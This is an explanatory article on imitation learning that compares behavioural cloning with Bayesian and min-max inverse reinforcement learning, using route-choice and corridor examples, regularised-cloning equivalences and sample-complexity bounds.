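# Can reward inference from demonstrations need less data than behavioural cloning as models and tasks grow?

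## What do behavioural cloning and reward inference each learn from demonstrations?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a behaviour from an expert's demonstrations. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Most adults can drive across a city, for example, but hardly anyone could write down a formula for doing it well. Each demonstration records a sequence of situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in them. Behavioural cloning fits a rule that copies those actions. Reward inference, better known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), estimates the goal behind the actions and then finds a way to pursue it. Researchers have long expected reward inference to need fewer demonstrations. Whether it does depends on what each method uses besides the demonstrations, which resources one counts, and how one defines success.

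### Choosing routes through a city

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts behavioural cloning and reward inference using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. Such problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process. The *state* s is everything relevant about the current situation, here the robot's intersection and its destination. An *action* a is turning left, turning right or going straight on. The *dynamics* T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a city, these probabilities are mostly near zero or one, apart from closures and missed exits. The *reward* R(s) assigns a number to each state, for example minus the minutes it takes to drive that stretch of road. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

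Reward is immediate, and a good driver looks further ahead than that. A slow side street can be worth taking because it leads to the motorway. The long-run value of an action captures this:

Q\*(s, a; R) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′; R)

The sum is over next states s′, V\*(s′; R) is the largest Q\* available at s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *planner* finds Q\* for a given reward. In the city, this means finding routes.

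### What cloning fits

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as n separate pairs of a state and an action and looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. It minimises

L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over whatever set of policies the learner can represent, its policy class. Suppose the expert passed one intersection ten times, turned right eight times and went straight on twice. If the policy is a plain table with a separate entry for each intersection, the minimum lies at the observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, where the average loss at that intersection is about 0.50. An even split would give 0.69.

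The loss does not depend on the table's entries for intersections the expert never passed. A neural network still produces an answer there because it shares parameters between intersections, but that answer depends on its architecture, its training, and how similar the new intersection looks to the old ones. The formula does not include the dynamics or which destinations are worth reaching, so nobody has to supply a map, which is much of cloning's appeal.

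### What reward inference fits

Reward inference goes round a loop: propose a reward, plan for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, revise the reward. To make the comparison one needs a model of how a person with a given reward would act, and a model of a perfect driver is too brittle, because a single wrong turn would rule out the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that better actions are exponentially more likely. The result is the soft-optimal policy:

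π_R(a | s) = exp(α Q\*(s, a; R)) / Z(s; R)

Here Z(s; R) is the sum of exp(α Q\*(s, b; R)) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to one. α represents confidence in the expert's competence, and 1/α is the temperature. If the motorway is worth 2 units more than the local road, a driver with α = 1 takes the motorway 88% of the time. This figure drops to 73% with α = 0.5 and approaches 100% as α grows.

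*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a closely related model, in which the demonstrator maximises return (the discounted sum of rewards) plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The resulting policy is also exponential in a long-run value, but that value includes the effects of the demonstrator's own later randomness, whereas Q\* is calculated as if driving were faultless from the next intersection onwards.

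Bayesian IRL adds a prior P(R), a distribution over rewards that states how plausible each one is before any demonstration comes in. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, so the probabilities of the separate actions multiply, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Their own compact version combines the normalisers Z into a single constant. Keeping them inside π_R seems safer because they vary with R. Without them, adding the same bonus to every state would make a reward look better supported by the data, even though the bonus doesn't affect which route anyone chooses.

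A toy example shows how reward inference could need less data. A driver cares about either minutes or avoiding motorways, and the two rewards are equally likely at first. At each of three intersections, the motorway scores 2 units higher than the alternative under the first reward and 2 units lower under the second, with α = 1. One recorded motorway choice raises the probability of "cares about minutes" from 50% to 88%, and a second choice at another intersection raises it to 98%. The posterior then gives an 87% probability that the driver will take the motorway at the third intersection, where the expert has never been. A cloned table can't predict anything there. Most of this saving comes from allowing only two rewards, and a cloning method restricted to the two corresponding policies would have made the same prediction.

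Realistic problems have too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk. Each step proposes a reward close to the current one and recomputes the long-run values, running the planner again only if the best policy has changed. The walk moves to the proposed reward with a probability that depends on how its posterior compares with the current reward's. Averaging the samples gives a mean reward, and by their theorem, planning for that mean gives a policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior.

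According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), Choi and Kim objected to averaging over many rewards because the mean can produce a policy at odds with the demonstrations. They preferred to use the single most probable reward.

Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that some differences between rewards, such as overall scale, never affect the best policy, while others affect it only in states the expert never visited. In those cases, the inferred reward depends on the prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at low and high values when a few states are goals.

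### The claim that rewards are succinct

Researchers have expected reward inference to need less data than cloning for about as long as the algorithms for it have existed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward, not the policy, is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Ramachandran and Amir repeated the claim, qualified it with "generally", and concluded that inverse reinforcement learning was likely to be the most effective way to learn from an expert. Neither statement reports a measurement. Ramachandran and Amir did test their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, but they compared it with Ng and Russell's earlier reward-inference algorithm, so the results don't show whether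 it needs less data than cloning.

The claim is attractive for problems like route choice. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied reward inference to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. It described each step of a route with 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The reward had only 22 weights, far fewer numbers than a table of the right turn at every intersection for every destination.

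But much of a reward's compactness comes from the choice of features. A reward with a free value for each of N states has N parameters, the same number as a policy table with two possible actions per state. The reward needs fewer parameters when somebody knows which features matter, or has a prior that favours those features.

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) argue in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that learning from little data requires the most compact description of the behaviour, which may be a reward or a policy depending on the task. They give footstep planning for a four-legged robot as a case for learning the reward, because a robot with a measure of which footholds are stable can choose footholds on terrain the demonstrations never covered. Manipulation tends to favour learning the policy, because it is hard to identify the features of a scene that a reward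 should depend on, while one can often learn the distribution of the expert's movements directly. If they are right, succinctness does not favour rewards in general, and we should expect reward inference to save data on tasks that involve planning over long horizons.

### Compounding error

Cloning's loss can also understate how often the policy will make mistakes in use. The loss averages over states that the *expert* reached, but once the cloned policy is driving, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose it takes a wrong turn at one intersection in a hundred. That is a low error rate on the recorded drives, but on a trip through a hundred intersections, the chance of at least one wrong turn is about 63%, and a wrong turn may take the car onto a street that appears in no demonstration. Its error rate there can be much higher, so a second mistake becomes more likely and may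 take the car even further from the expert's routes. This process is commonly called compounding error. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as a form of covariate shift, a mismatch between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use.

With reward inference, unlike cloning, a planner can recover from the unfamiliar street by computing a new route to the destination, as a satellite navigation device does after a missed exit. The planner needs a map that includes the street and a reward that is roughly right there. The reward may be wrong there, because rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well may disagree in exactly the places the expert avoided. A preference for fast roads probably carries over to a new street, but if the reward has a separate parameter for every street, only the prior determines the new street's value.

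Cloning can correct the mismatch with the DAgger algorithm, which Gammelli and colleagues describe. The cloned policy drives, the expert gives the correct action for each state it reached, and the learner refits the policy on the enlarged data set. But the expert has to keep labelling new states, and the learner has to be allowed to drive on the road.

### What counts as needing less data

Sample efficiency normally means how few demonstrations a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Demonstrations are one of three limited resources, along with compute and interactions with the environment, which are trial runs by the learner in the real world or a simulator.

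Plain behavioural cloning needs no interaction with the environment and uses its compute on one supervised fit. Bayesian IRL with known dynamics also needs no interaction, but as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, testing each candidate reward means solving a decision problem, and the compute required usually scales poorly with the number of states. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small discrete ones. If the dynamics are unknown, some methods use trial runs instead of a model of the dynamics, and Osa and colleagues warn that these methods need many sampled trajectories. A method can therefore need ten fewer demonstrations but a million more simulated steps. This is worthwhile if the expert is a surgeon and the simulator is good, but not if each trial run wears out a robot.

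The amount of demonstration data depends on whether we count trajectories or samples. Osa and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment by Abbeel and Ng in which the expert's data were a single trajectory of 1,200 samples. That could count as one demonstration or as 1,200 examples, though the examples are far from independent because each state follows from the last.

Performance is just as slippery, and at least three yardsticks are in use:

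- *Held-out action likelihood* is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions in demonstrations kept out of training. Cloning optimises the same quantity on its training data. Because it covers only states the expert visited, it can miss compounding error entirely.
- *Return on the same task* is the reward the learner collects when it acts for itself, scored by the expert's true reward, which the experimenter has to know or approximate. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed at this target: performance close to the expert's under the unknown reward, whether or not the algorithm recovers that reward.
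- *Return after a change* applies the same score once the dynamics or the starting states differ from those in the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir had this in mind when they argued that a known reward lets a learner compute a new policy for a changed environment.

Osa and colleagues found no established way of evaluating imitation learning in 2018, so older efficiency claims often need to be put in common terms before they can be compared. To call one method "more sample efficient" than another, a study has to specify the amount of data allowed and the performance measure, and the ranking of the methods can depend on those choices.

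Suppose a commuter drives the same route to work every morning, and five of the drives are recorded. A table learned by behavioural cloning puts nearly all its probability on the correct turns, so following it leads to the office. Bayesian reward inference finds many rewards that fit the recordings, and at a moderate temperature it leaves some probability on other turns, so it is likely to do worse on held-out likelihood and no better on return. If a bridge on the route closes, the reward learner can use an updated map to plan a detour, while the cloned table has no entries for the streets involved. This comparison is lopsided unless the cloning method also gets the map. If the driver is instead a courier with a new destination each day, reward inference may win on held-out likelihood as well, because a preference for fast roads carries over between destinations and most individual turns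 do not. In a large city where planning takes a lot of computation, a team with many recorded drives and little compute might still choose cloning.

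## In what sense is Bayesian reward inference a regularised form of behavioural cloning?

Bayesian reward inference scores a reward by how probable it makes the expert's recorded actions, and behavioural cloning scores a policy in the same way. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior over rewards is therefore the cloning loss, evaluated at the policy the planner computes from each reward, plus a term from the prior. This extra term is a regulariser because it favours some rewards before any data come in, and so limits how closely the learner fits the accidents of a small sample. "Regularised cloning" thus describes Bayesian reward inference exactly. For other kinds of reward inference the description holds only under certain conditions, and it covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

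### From Bayes' theorem to a penalised cloning loss

Written out in full, Bayes' theorem for a reward R and demonstrations D reads:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

To find P(D | R), follow the expert through a demonstration. At each step the dynamics produce a state, and the expert then picks an action with probability π_R(a | s):

P(D | R) = Π T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) π_R(aₜ | sₜ)

The first T stands for the probability of the starting state. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

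log P(R | D) = Σ log π_R(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + log P(R) − log P(D)

The sum over T is the same for every reward, because the road network doesn't depend on the driver's tastes. P(D) is also the same for every reward, since it averages over all of them. Both go into a constant:

log P(R | D) = Σ log π_R(aₜ | sₜ) + log P(R) + constant

Multiplying by −1/n brings back the cloning loss L from the previous section:

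−(1/n) log P(R | D) = L(π_R) − (1/n) log P(R) + constant

The most probable reward is therefore the one that minimises the sum of its policy's cloning loss and a penalty for being implausible under the prior. The penalty shrinks as 1/n, so it matters most when demonstrations are few. Reward inference also regularises by considering only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the reward class. More data never lifts this restriction, so if the expert's policy lies outside that set, some misspecification error remains.

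Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the transition terms cancel when the dynamics are known and the expert's policy depends only on the current state. The planner still uses the dynamics to compute π_R, so a cloning method without a model of the dynamics can't compute it.

Their version is also more general than the one above because it replaces the fixed planner with a second prior, over the policies an expert with a given reward might follow. If the expert's temperature is unknown, for example, each reward corresponds to a range of policies, from careless to nearly perfect, and the likelihood averages over them. If this second prior were the same for every reward, the demonstrations would carry no information about the reward, and the method would reduce to ordinary Bayesian cloning. Any advantage reward inference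 has over cloning must therefore come from the assumed link between rewards and behaviour.

### A corridor with nine cells

An expert moves along a row of nine cells, numbered from left to right, and each cell is equally likely to be its goal. The expert steps towards the goal with probability 0.9, and once there it steps left or right with probability 0.5 each. (In the soft-optimal formula with α = 1, a gap of about 2.2 between the long-run values of two actions gives 0.9.) The expert steps right at cell 5 and again at cell 6.

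If the goal is cell 7, 8 or 9, both steps went towards it, and the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For cell 6 it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, for cell 5 it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and for each of cells 1 to 4 it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The likelihoods for all nine cells add up to 2.97. Cells 7 to 9 account for 2.43 of that, so their combined posterior probability is about 0.82.

Bayesian reward inference predicts what the expert would do at cell 2, where the expert has never been observed, by weighting each goal's prediction by that goal's posterior probability. Every goal except 1 and 2 gives "right" a probability of 0.9. Goals 1 and 2 have a combined posterior probability of less than 0.01, so the predicted chance of "right" is about 0.90.

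A cloning method could also use a prior, but a separate one for each cell. Suppose each prior treats every probability of stepping right, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. One observed step right in each of cells 5 and 6 then raises the estimates there to two thirds. The estimate for cell 2 stays at 0.5, even after a thousand demonstrations that never pass through that cell.

| Cell | Goal prior, before any data | Goal prior, after two steps | Separate prior per cell, after two steps |
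|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Both learners use the same likelihood but different priors over policies. Reward inference uses the policy prior induced by drawing a goal and planning for it, which here contains just nine policies, each with a single turning point. Under that prior, a step right at cell 5 is evidence about the action at cell 2, which it can't be under behavioural cloning's separate priors for each cell.

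Only part of reward inference's prediction for cell 2 comes from the expert. Seven of the nine possible goals lie to the right of cell 2, so the goal prior already gave 0.77 before the expert moved, as the first column shows. Of the 0.40 difference between 0.90 and 0.50, roughly 0.27 comes from the layout of the corridor and the assumption of a single goal, and only 0.13 from the two demonstrated steps. A comparison that credits the whole difference to efficient use of demonstrations would overstate that efficiency.

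The prior can also be wrong. Suppose the expert heads for whichever end of the corridor is nearer, so that at cell 2 it steps left nine times in ten. The goal learner's average loss there would be about 2.05, against 0.69 for the cloner, which gives left and right equal probability. No single goal reproduces this behaviour, so further demonstrations wouldn't fully correct the error.

In this example, the penalty term log P(R) equals log(1/9) for every goal, so it does not affect their ranking. If we want only the most probable goal, all of the regularisation comes from restricting the choice to nine policies.

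### One best reward or an average over many

Minimising a penalised loss returns a single reward, the one with the highest posterior probability. In the corridor, three goals tie for the highest, at 0.27 each. The choice among them doesn't matter at cell 2, where all three predict "right" with probability 0.9, but it does at cell 8, where they predict it with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging over the full posterior gives 0.43 at cell 8, which fairly reflects how little the learner can infer about that cell from the two steps.

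So "regularised cloning" covers two procedures. Taking the best reward is penalised maximum likelihood, the usual sense of regularisation in machine learning. Averaging policies is Bayesian cloning under the induced policy prior, and it can produce a policy that no reward in the class would produce, as the 0.43 at cell 8 shows. Ramachandran and Amir's method differs from both because it averages the rewards and then plans once for the mean reward.

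The most probable reward need not give the most probable policy. Suppose three rewards fit the data equally well and have prior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the second and third lead to the same policy. The first reward is the most probable, but the most probable policy is the one shared by the other two, with probability 0.6. This happens often in reward inference because many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so it matters whether the regulariser is over rewards or over policies.

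One of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampling procedures takes its candidate policies from the induced policy prior. It draws a reward from the reward prior and a temperature from a gamma distribution, then computes a policy from them by planning. It accepts or rejects that policy by comparing how likely the recorded actions are under it and under the current policy, using the same likelihood as behavioural cloning.

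### Does the equivalence hold beyond the Bayesian case?

Many reward-inference methods never compute a likelihood. They look for a reward under which the expert's behaviour comes closest to the best achievable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the standard form of this idea, which they call min-max IRL and which underlies both maximum causal entropy IRL and adversarial imitation. For a candidate reward r, the loss is

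J\*(r) − (average total reward of the demonstrations)

where J\*(r) is the highest expected total that any policy can reach, counting a bonus of β times the policy's randomness. The temperature β corresponds to 1/α in the earlier notation. Soft-optimal policies here are those of the maximum causal entropy model.

Theorem 3.1 of their paper connects this loss with likelihood fitting in two directions. The first starts from a class of rewards and shows that min-max IRL over the class is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies of that class. "Equivalent" means that the candidates on each side match one to one (counting rewards that lead to the same policy as one) and that both losses rank them identically. This always holds with unlimited data, and it holds with finite data if the dynamics are deterministic.

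The reason is an identity for a single demonstration:

J\*(r) − Σ rₜ + Σ δₜ = −β Σ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ)

The left side contains the min-max loss and a residual, and the right side is β times the cloning loss, summed over steps. Each δₜ is the value of the state the expert reached minus the value the expert could expect when it chose the action, so it measures luck. With deterministic dynamics every δₜ is zero, and the min-max loss equals β times the cloning loss. With random dynamics the δₜ average to zero over infinitely many demonstrations, but not over a small sample.

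Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example of how large the gap can be. The expert starts in state x and can take action a, which always leads to state y, or action b, which leads to x or y with equal probability. Rewards come only at the second step. In the one recorded trajectory, the expert takes b, lands in y, and collects the reward there. Under one of the rewards they test, which makes y the better state, the cloning loss is 1.29 and the min-max loss is only 0.35. The difference of 0.94 is due to luck, because b was a poor choice under this reward but happened to lead to the better state. The cloning loss is high because the reward makes the choice of b improbable, whereas the min-max loss mostly reflects the good result.

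The residual also affects optimisation. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward, so it has no misleading local minima. The likelihood loss can be non-convex when the dynamics are random. In the same example, it equals 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them, so a search that only moves downhill could get stuck on the wrong side.

The posterior identity still holds. Bayes' theorem uses the likelihood of the observed data, including any effects of luck, so log P(R | D) equals the cloning log-likelihood plus the log prior on any finite data set, whatever the dynamics. But the broader claim that *all* reward inference is cloning over soft-optimal policies does not hold.

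The other direction of the theorem starts from a class of policies. Maximum likelihood over the class, which is plain behavioural cloning, is equivalent to min-max IRL with the rewards

r(s, a) = β log p(a | s)

one for each policy p in the class. This holds on finite data and under random dynamics as well. Take the driver from the previous section, who turned right at an intersection with frequency 0.8 and went straight on with frequency 0.2. With β = 1 the rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. At the last step of a trip, the soft value of being at the intersection is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0. The same calculation then gives zero one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Every state has value zero, so no state is luckier to reach than another, and the residual vanishes.

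Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards myopic. An agent that maximises one has no reason to look ahead, because the reward already reflects how attractive each action is in each state. The theorem also requires the log-probabilities to be bounded. This excludes a raw frequency table containing zeros, because an action the expert never took would get a reward of minus infinity.

This second direction does not give cloning the advantages of reward inference, because the equivalent reward class is exactly as large as cloning's policy class and therefore doesn't restrict the policies. Reward inference needs fewer demonstrations only if its reward class excludes most policies, a requirement that is hard to meet with large, flexible reward models. The paper also derives how fast the errors fall as demonstrations accumulate, and uses this to advise on choosing a method. Leaving computation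 aside, it favours reward inference if a reward with few parameters explains the expert's behaviour and the policy is hard to write down directly. It favours cloning if a simple policy class contains the expert's policy and no reward in the chosen class produces it.

### A family of rewards for every policy

The myopic reward is only one of many that explain a given policy. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the whole family. Choose any function f that assigns a number to each state, and define

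R(s, a) = f(s) + β log π(a | s) − γ E[f(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state. Then π is soft-optimal for R. To check this, suppose that f(s) is the value of each state. The long-run value of an action is R(s, a) plus γ E[f(s′)], which comes to f(s) + β log π(a | s). Exponentiating and summing over actions gives back f(s), because the probabilities π(a | s) add up to one. The guess is therefore consistent, and the actions get exactly the probabilities in π. Setting f to zero everywhere gives the myopic reward.

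The family has one free parameter for each state. All its members give the recorded actions the same probability, so the choice between them again depends only on the prior.

In the corridor, two different rewards can produce exactly the same policy of heading for cell 7. To keep the numbers simple, assume no discounting and β = 1. With f = 0, the reward lists the expert's habits, giving −0.11 for a step towards cell 7, −2.30 for a step away from it, and −0.69 for either step at cell 7 itself. If f(s) is instead −1.10 times the distance from cell 7, the reward describes a goal, giving 0.41 in cell 7 and −1.20 in every other cell, whichever way the expert steps (apart from bumping into the end walls).

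Belomestny and colleagues remove the ambiguity by choosing the reward in the family with the smallest average square. Their algorithm starts by cloning the expert, fitting a policy by penalised maximum likelihood. It takes β times the policy's log-probabilities as a first reward, then solves a linear system for the f that minimises the average square of the resulting reward. Their guarantees concern the distance to this least-squares reward, which need not be the expert's own. In the corridor, if we weight actions by how often the expert takes them and cells equally, the habit reward has an average square of about 0.5 and the goal reward well over 1, so the habit reward ranks ahead of the goal reward. Weighting both actions equally reverses the order. The convention makes the answer unique, but it doesn't seem to give a principled reason to expect that answer to be a goal.

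### Algorithms that write the regulariser down

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call Bayesian inference over rewards an ideal answer to the ambiguity, but repeated planning takes so much computation that the method is generally limited to small problems. An approach that needs less computation keeps the cloning loss and adds a penalty on the reward that the cloned policy implies.

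This is also where the phrase "regularised cloning" appears in the literature, though the general argument doesn't seem to have a single author. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave the posterior in 2011 but did not present it as a form of cloning. Belomestny and colleagues write reward inference as average log-likelihood minus a regulariser on the reward, but they only mention this as a natural approach and then take a different one. The explicit comparison with cloning comes from work on specific algorithms that are not Bayesian.

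Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, started from a classifier that gives every action in every state a score q(s, a) and pushes the expert's action above the others by a margin. They then treated the scores as long-run values. Any set of long-run values implies a reward, obtained by running the planner's equation backwards:

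R_q(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[max q(s′, a′)]

The penalty is the average absolute size of this implied reward. Estimating it requires example transitions, which can come from anyone acting in the environment, but no planning. In Bayesian terms, an absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero and so expresses the belief that most states carry little reward. However, the combined loss matches the posterior only loosely, because the margin loss is not a log-likelihood. Piot and colleagues also estimate the penalty from single observed next states, which makes it stronger than they intended when the dynamics are random. The combined loss is not convex, and they do not guarantee finding its minimum.

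Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, built on this work with an algorithm called soft Q imitation learning. The learner gets a reward of 1 for every transition in the demonstrations and 0 for every transition it experiences itself, and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the two. Reddy and colleagues interpret the algorithm as a "regularized variant of BC" (behavioural cloning). They add a penalty on the squared implied reward to the cloning loss, and show that the gradient of this sum matches that of their algorithm except for one additional term, which lowers the value of the starting state. Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, describe the algorithm in the same way.

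The action values learned by cloning always satisfy the planner's equation for the reward they imply, as the family of rewards above shows. This contradicts Reddy and colleagues' motivation for the penalty, which is that these values do not in general satisfy the equation for any reward. The penalty instead adds a preference for small implied rewards. Because the derivation squares the reward to make the penalty smooth, the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, though the paper calls it a sparsity prior. It therefore favours rewards that are small everywhere over rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

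The penalty also helps in states the expert never visited. If the implied reward there is close to zero, an action can have a high value only by leading to demonstrated states, so a learner that strays tends to return. In the corridor, soft Q imitation learning would step right from cell 2, which is also the more likely step under the goal prior. From cell 7 it would tend to turn back to cell 6, where it can repeat a demonstrated step, while the goal prior gives a 0.65 chance of carrying on to the right. Both learners are regularised cloners, and they behave differently at cell 7 because their regularisers differ. Reddy and colleagues also found signs that their algorithm performs better than the penalised cloning loss from which they derived it, so interpreting it as regularised cloning probably leaves out part of why it works.

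Coherent soft imitation learning goes in the opposite order. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone first and read a reward off the result:

r(s, a) = β [log q(a | s) − log p(a | s)]

Here q is the cloned policy and p is a reference policy, such as one that chooses uniformly at random. The paper calls this reward coherent because the cloned policy is soft-optimal for it when the learner is penalised for departing from p. The paper credits Jacq and colleagues with a similar inversion in 2019. The method regularises the cloning step so that q falls back to p away from the demonstrations, which makes the reward zero there. The learner then refines the policy by reinforcement learning on this reward.

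Planning with the same temperature and reference policy as the reward returns the clone exactly, by the same calculation as for the myopic reward. Refinement can change the policy because the algorithm has a separate temperature for it, which can be set lower. Suppose the clone chooses one of two actions with probability 0.9 in a familiar state and is undecided in an unfamiliar one. With β = 1 in the reward and half that temperature in the planner, the next choice is worth about 0.25 in the familiar state and still zero in the unfamiliar one. The planner therefore steers towards states where the clone strongly favours one action. This gain needs interaction with the environment, a model of the dynamics or additional recorded transitions, so it does not come from the demonstrations alone.

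### Re-planning

The identity compares policies by how well they explain the recorded actions, but a learner that has inferred a reward need not act on the policy that explains them. In the corridor, the fitted policy steps away from the goal one time in ten because the expert did. A perfect clone of the expert would repeat this mistake, but a learner that has inferred the goal can avoid it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that their method produced policies better than the demonstrator's, as judged by the demonstrator's own reward.

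Changes in the dynamics matter more. If someone rewires the corridor's controls so that the "right" button moves the expert left and the "left" button moves it right, the two rewards for heading to cell 7, which data from the old corridor could never separate, lead to opposite behaviour. A learner that plans for the goal reward with the new dynamics swaps the buttons and still reaches cell 7. Planning for the habit reward leaves the policy unchanged, because the value of every state is zero under any dynamics when the reward is β log p. At cell 2 the learner still presses "right" nine times in ten and walks into the wall.

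Reward inference can therefore transfer to a new environment in a way that cloning cannot, but only if the prior or the reward class favours goals over habits. Uchibe and Doya note that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Fu and colleagues that builds a "disentangled" reward into its discriminator, learned rewards that carried over to unseen environments. A reward read directly off a clone probably would not carry over, because it has no shaping term f to turn the clone's habits into a goal.

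## How many demonstrations can a reward model save in theory?

Reward inference could need fewer demonstrations than cloning because its reward class rules out many of the policies in cloning's search space, and because its planner uses the environment's dynamics, which cloning does not use. Learning theory measures such savings with sample-complexity bounds, which typically give a number of demonstrations that is enough, with high probability, to bring the learner's expected return within ε of the expert's. In most of what follows, the total reward of one demonstration lies between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.1 means losing at most a tenth of the largest possible return.

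### Why the count of hypotheses enters as a logarithm

Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. The learner has a finite list Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks any policy that agrees with every recorded action. The learner can fail only if a bad policy fits all the data.

Call a policy bad if it would disagree with the expert somewhere along more than a fraction ε of trips. Such a policy agrees with one recorded trip with probability below 1 − ε, and with n independent trips with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). At most |Π| policies are bad, so the chance that any of them survives is below |Π| e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for n gives

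n = (log |Π| + log(1/δ)) / ε

A surviving policy then disagrees with the expert on at most a fraction ε of trips. At worst it loses all the reward on those trips, so its return falls short of the expert's by at most ε. The chance that a bad policy survives falls exponentially with the number of trips, so doubling the list of policies requires only 0.69/ε more demonstrations. For infinite classes, theorists count the policies needed to ensure that every member of the class is close to at least one of them. With d adjustable weights, the logarithm of that count grows roughly in proportion to d.

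### Counting policies or counting rewards

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tabulate guarantees of this kind for cloning and for adversarial imitation, which trains a policy against a learned reward that tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's. In each round of their own algorithm, the learner makes a trial run and shifts the reward towards whatever the expert collects more of. It then refits a set of plausible models of the dynamics and plans for the current reward under the most favourable of them. The trial runs supply the dynamics, so the bound on demonstrations depends only on the reward class, 𝓡. (The trial runs have their own bound, which grows as 1/ε² and with the complexity of the class of models.)

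For a deterministic expert in an environment with random dynamics, the two guarantees are, with constants dropped:

- cloning: log |Π| / ε
- adversarial imitation: σ² log |𝓡| / ε²

Here σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward across trips. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the cloning bound, which has the same form as the formula above.

A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 139. If the expert is heading for one of 100 candidate goals, there are only 100 possible rewards, and the logarithm is about 4.6. With σ² set to 1, the bounds are 139/ε demonstrations for cloning and 4.6/ε² for adversarial imitation. At ε = 0.1, these are 1,390 for cloning and 460 for adversarial imitation. The bounds are equal at ε = 4.6/139, or about 0.033. At ε = 0.01, cloning has the better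 guarantee, with 13,900 demonstrations against 46,000.

The crossing point is a rough estimate. A total reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and using that value moves the crossing to about 0.008. The estimate is also rough because Foster and colleagues' bound includes a factor of 8, while Li and colleagues leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

These are upper bounds, so each gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and either method may need far fewer. To prove that one method needs fewer than the other, we would need a lower bound for the second that is higher than the upper bound for the first. The known lower bounds for the 1/ε² regime are too weak for that. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has yet proved one in which 1/ε² is multiplied by the logarithm of the class size, even for small tabular problems.

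The 1/ε² arises because adversarial imitation estimates the expert's average total reward under every candidate reward, then looks for a policy that does as well under all of them, rather than eliminating policies that disagree with the recorded actions. An average over n trips is typically off by σ/√n. The largest error across |𝓡| such averages is bigger by a factor of about √(log |𝓡|), so keeping it within ε takes about n = σ² log |𝓡| / ε² trips. Random traffic makes the averages noisy even if the driver is perfectly consistent, but it doesn't affect whether two policies choose the same turn.

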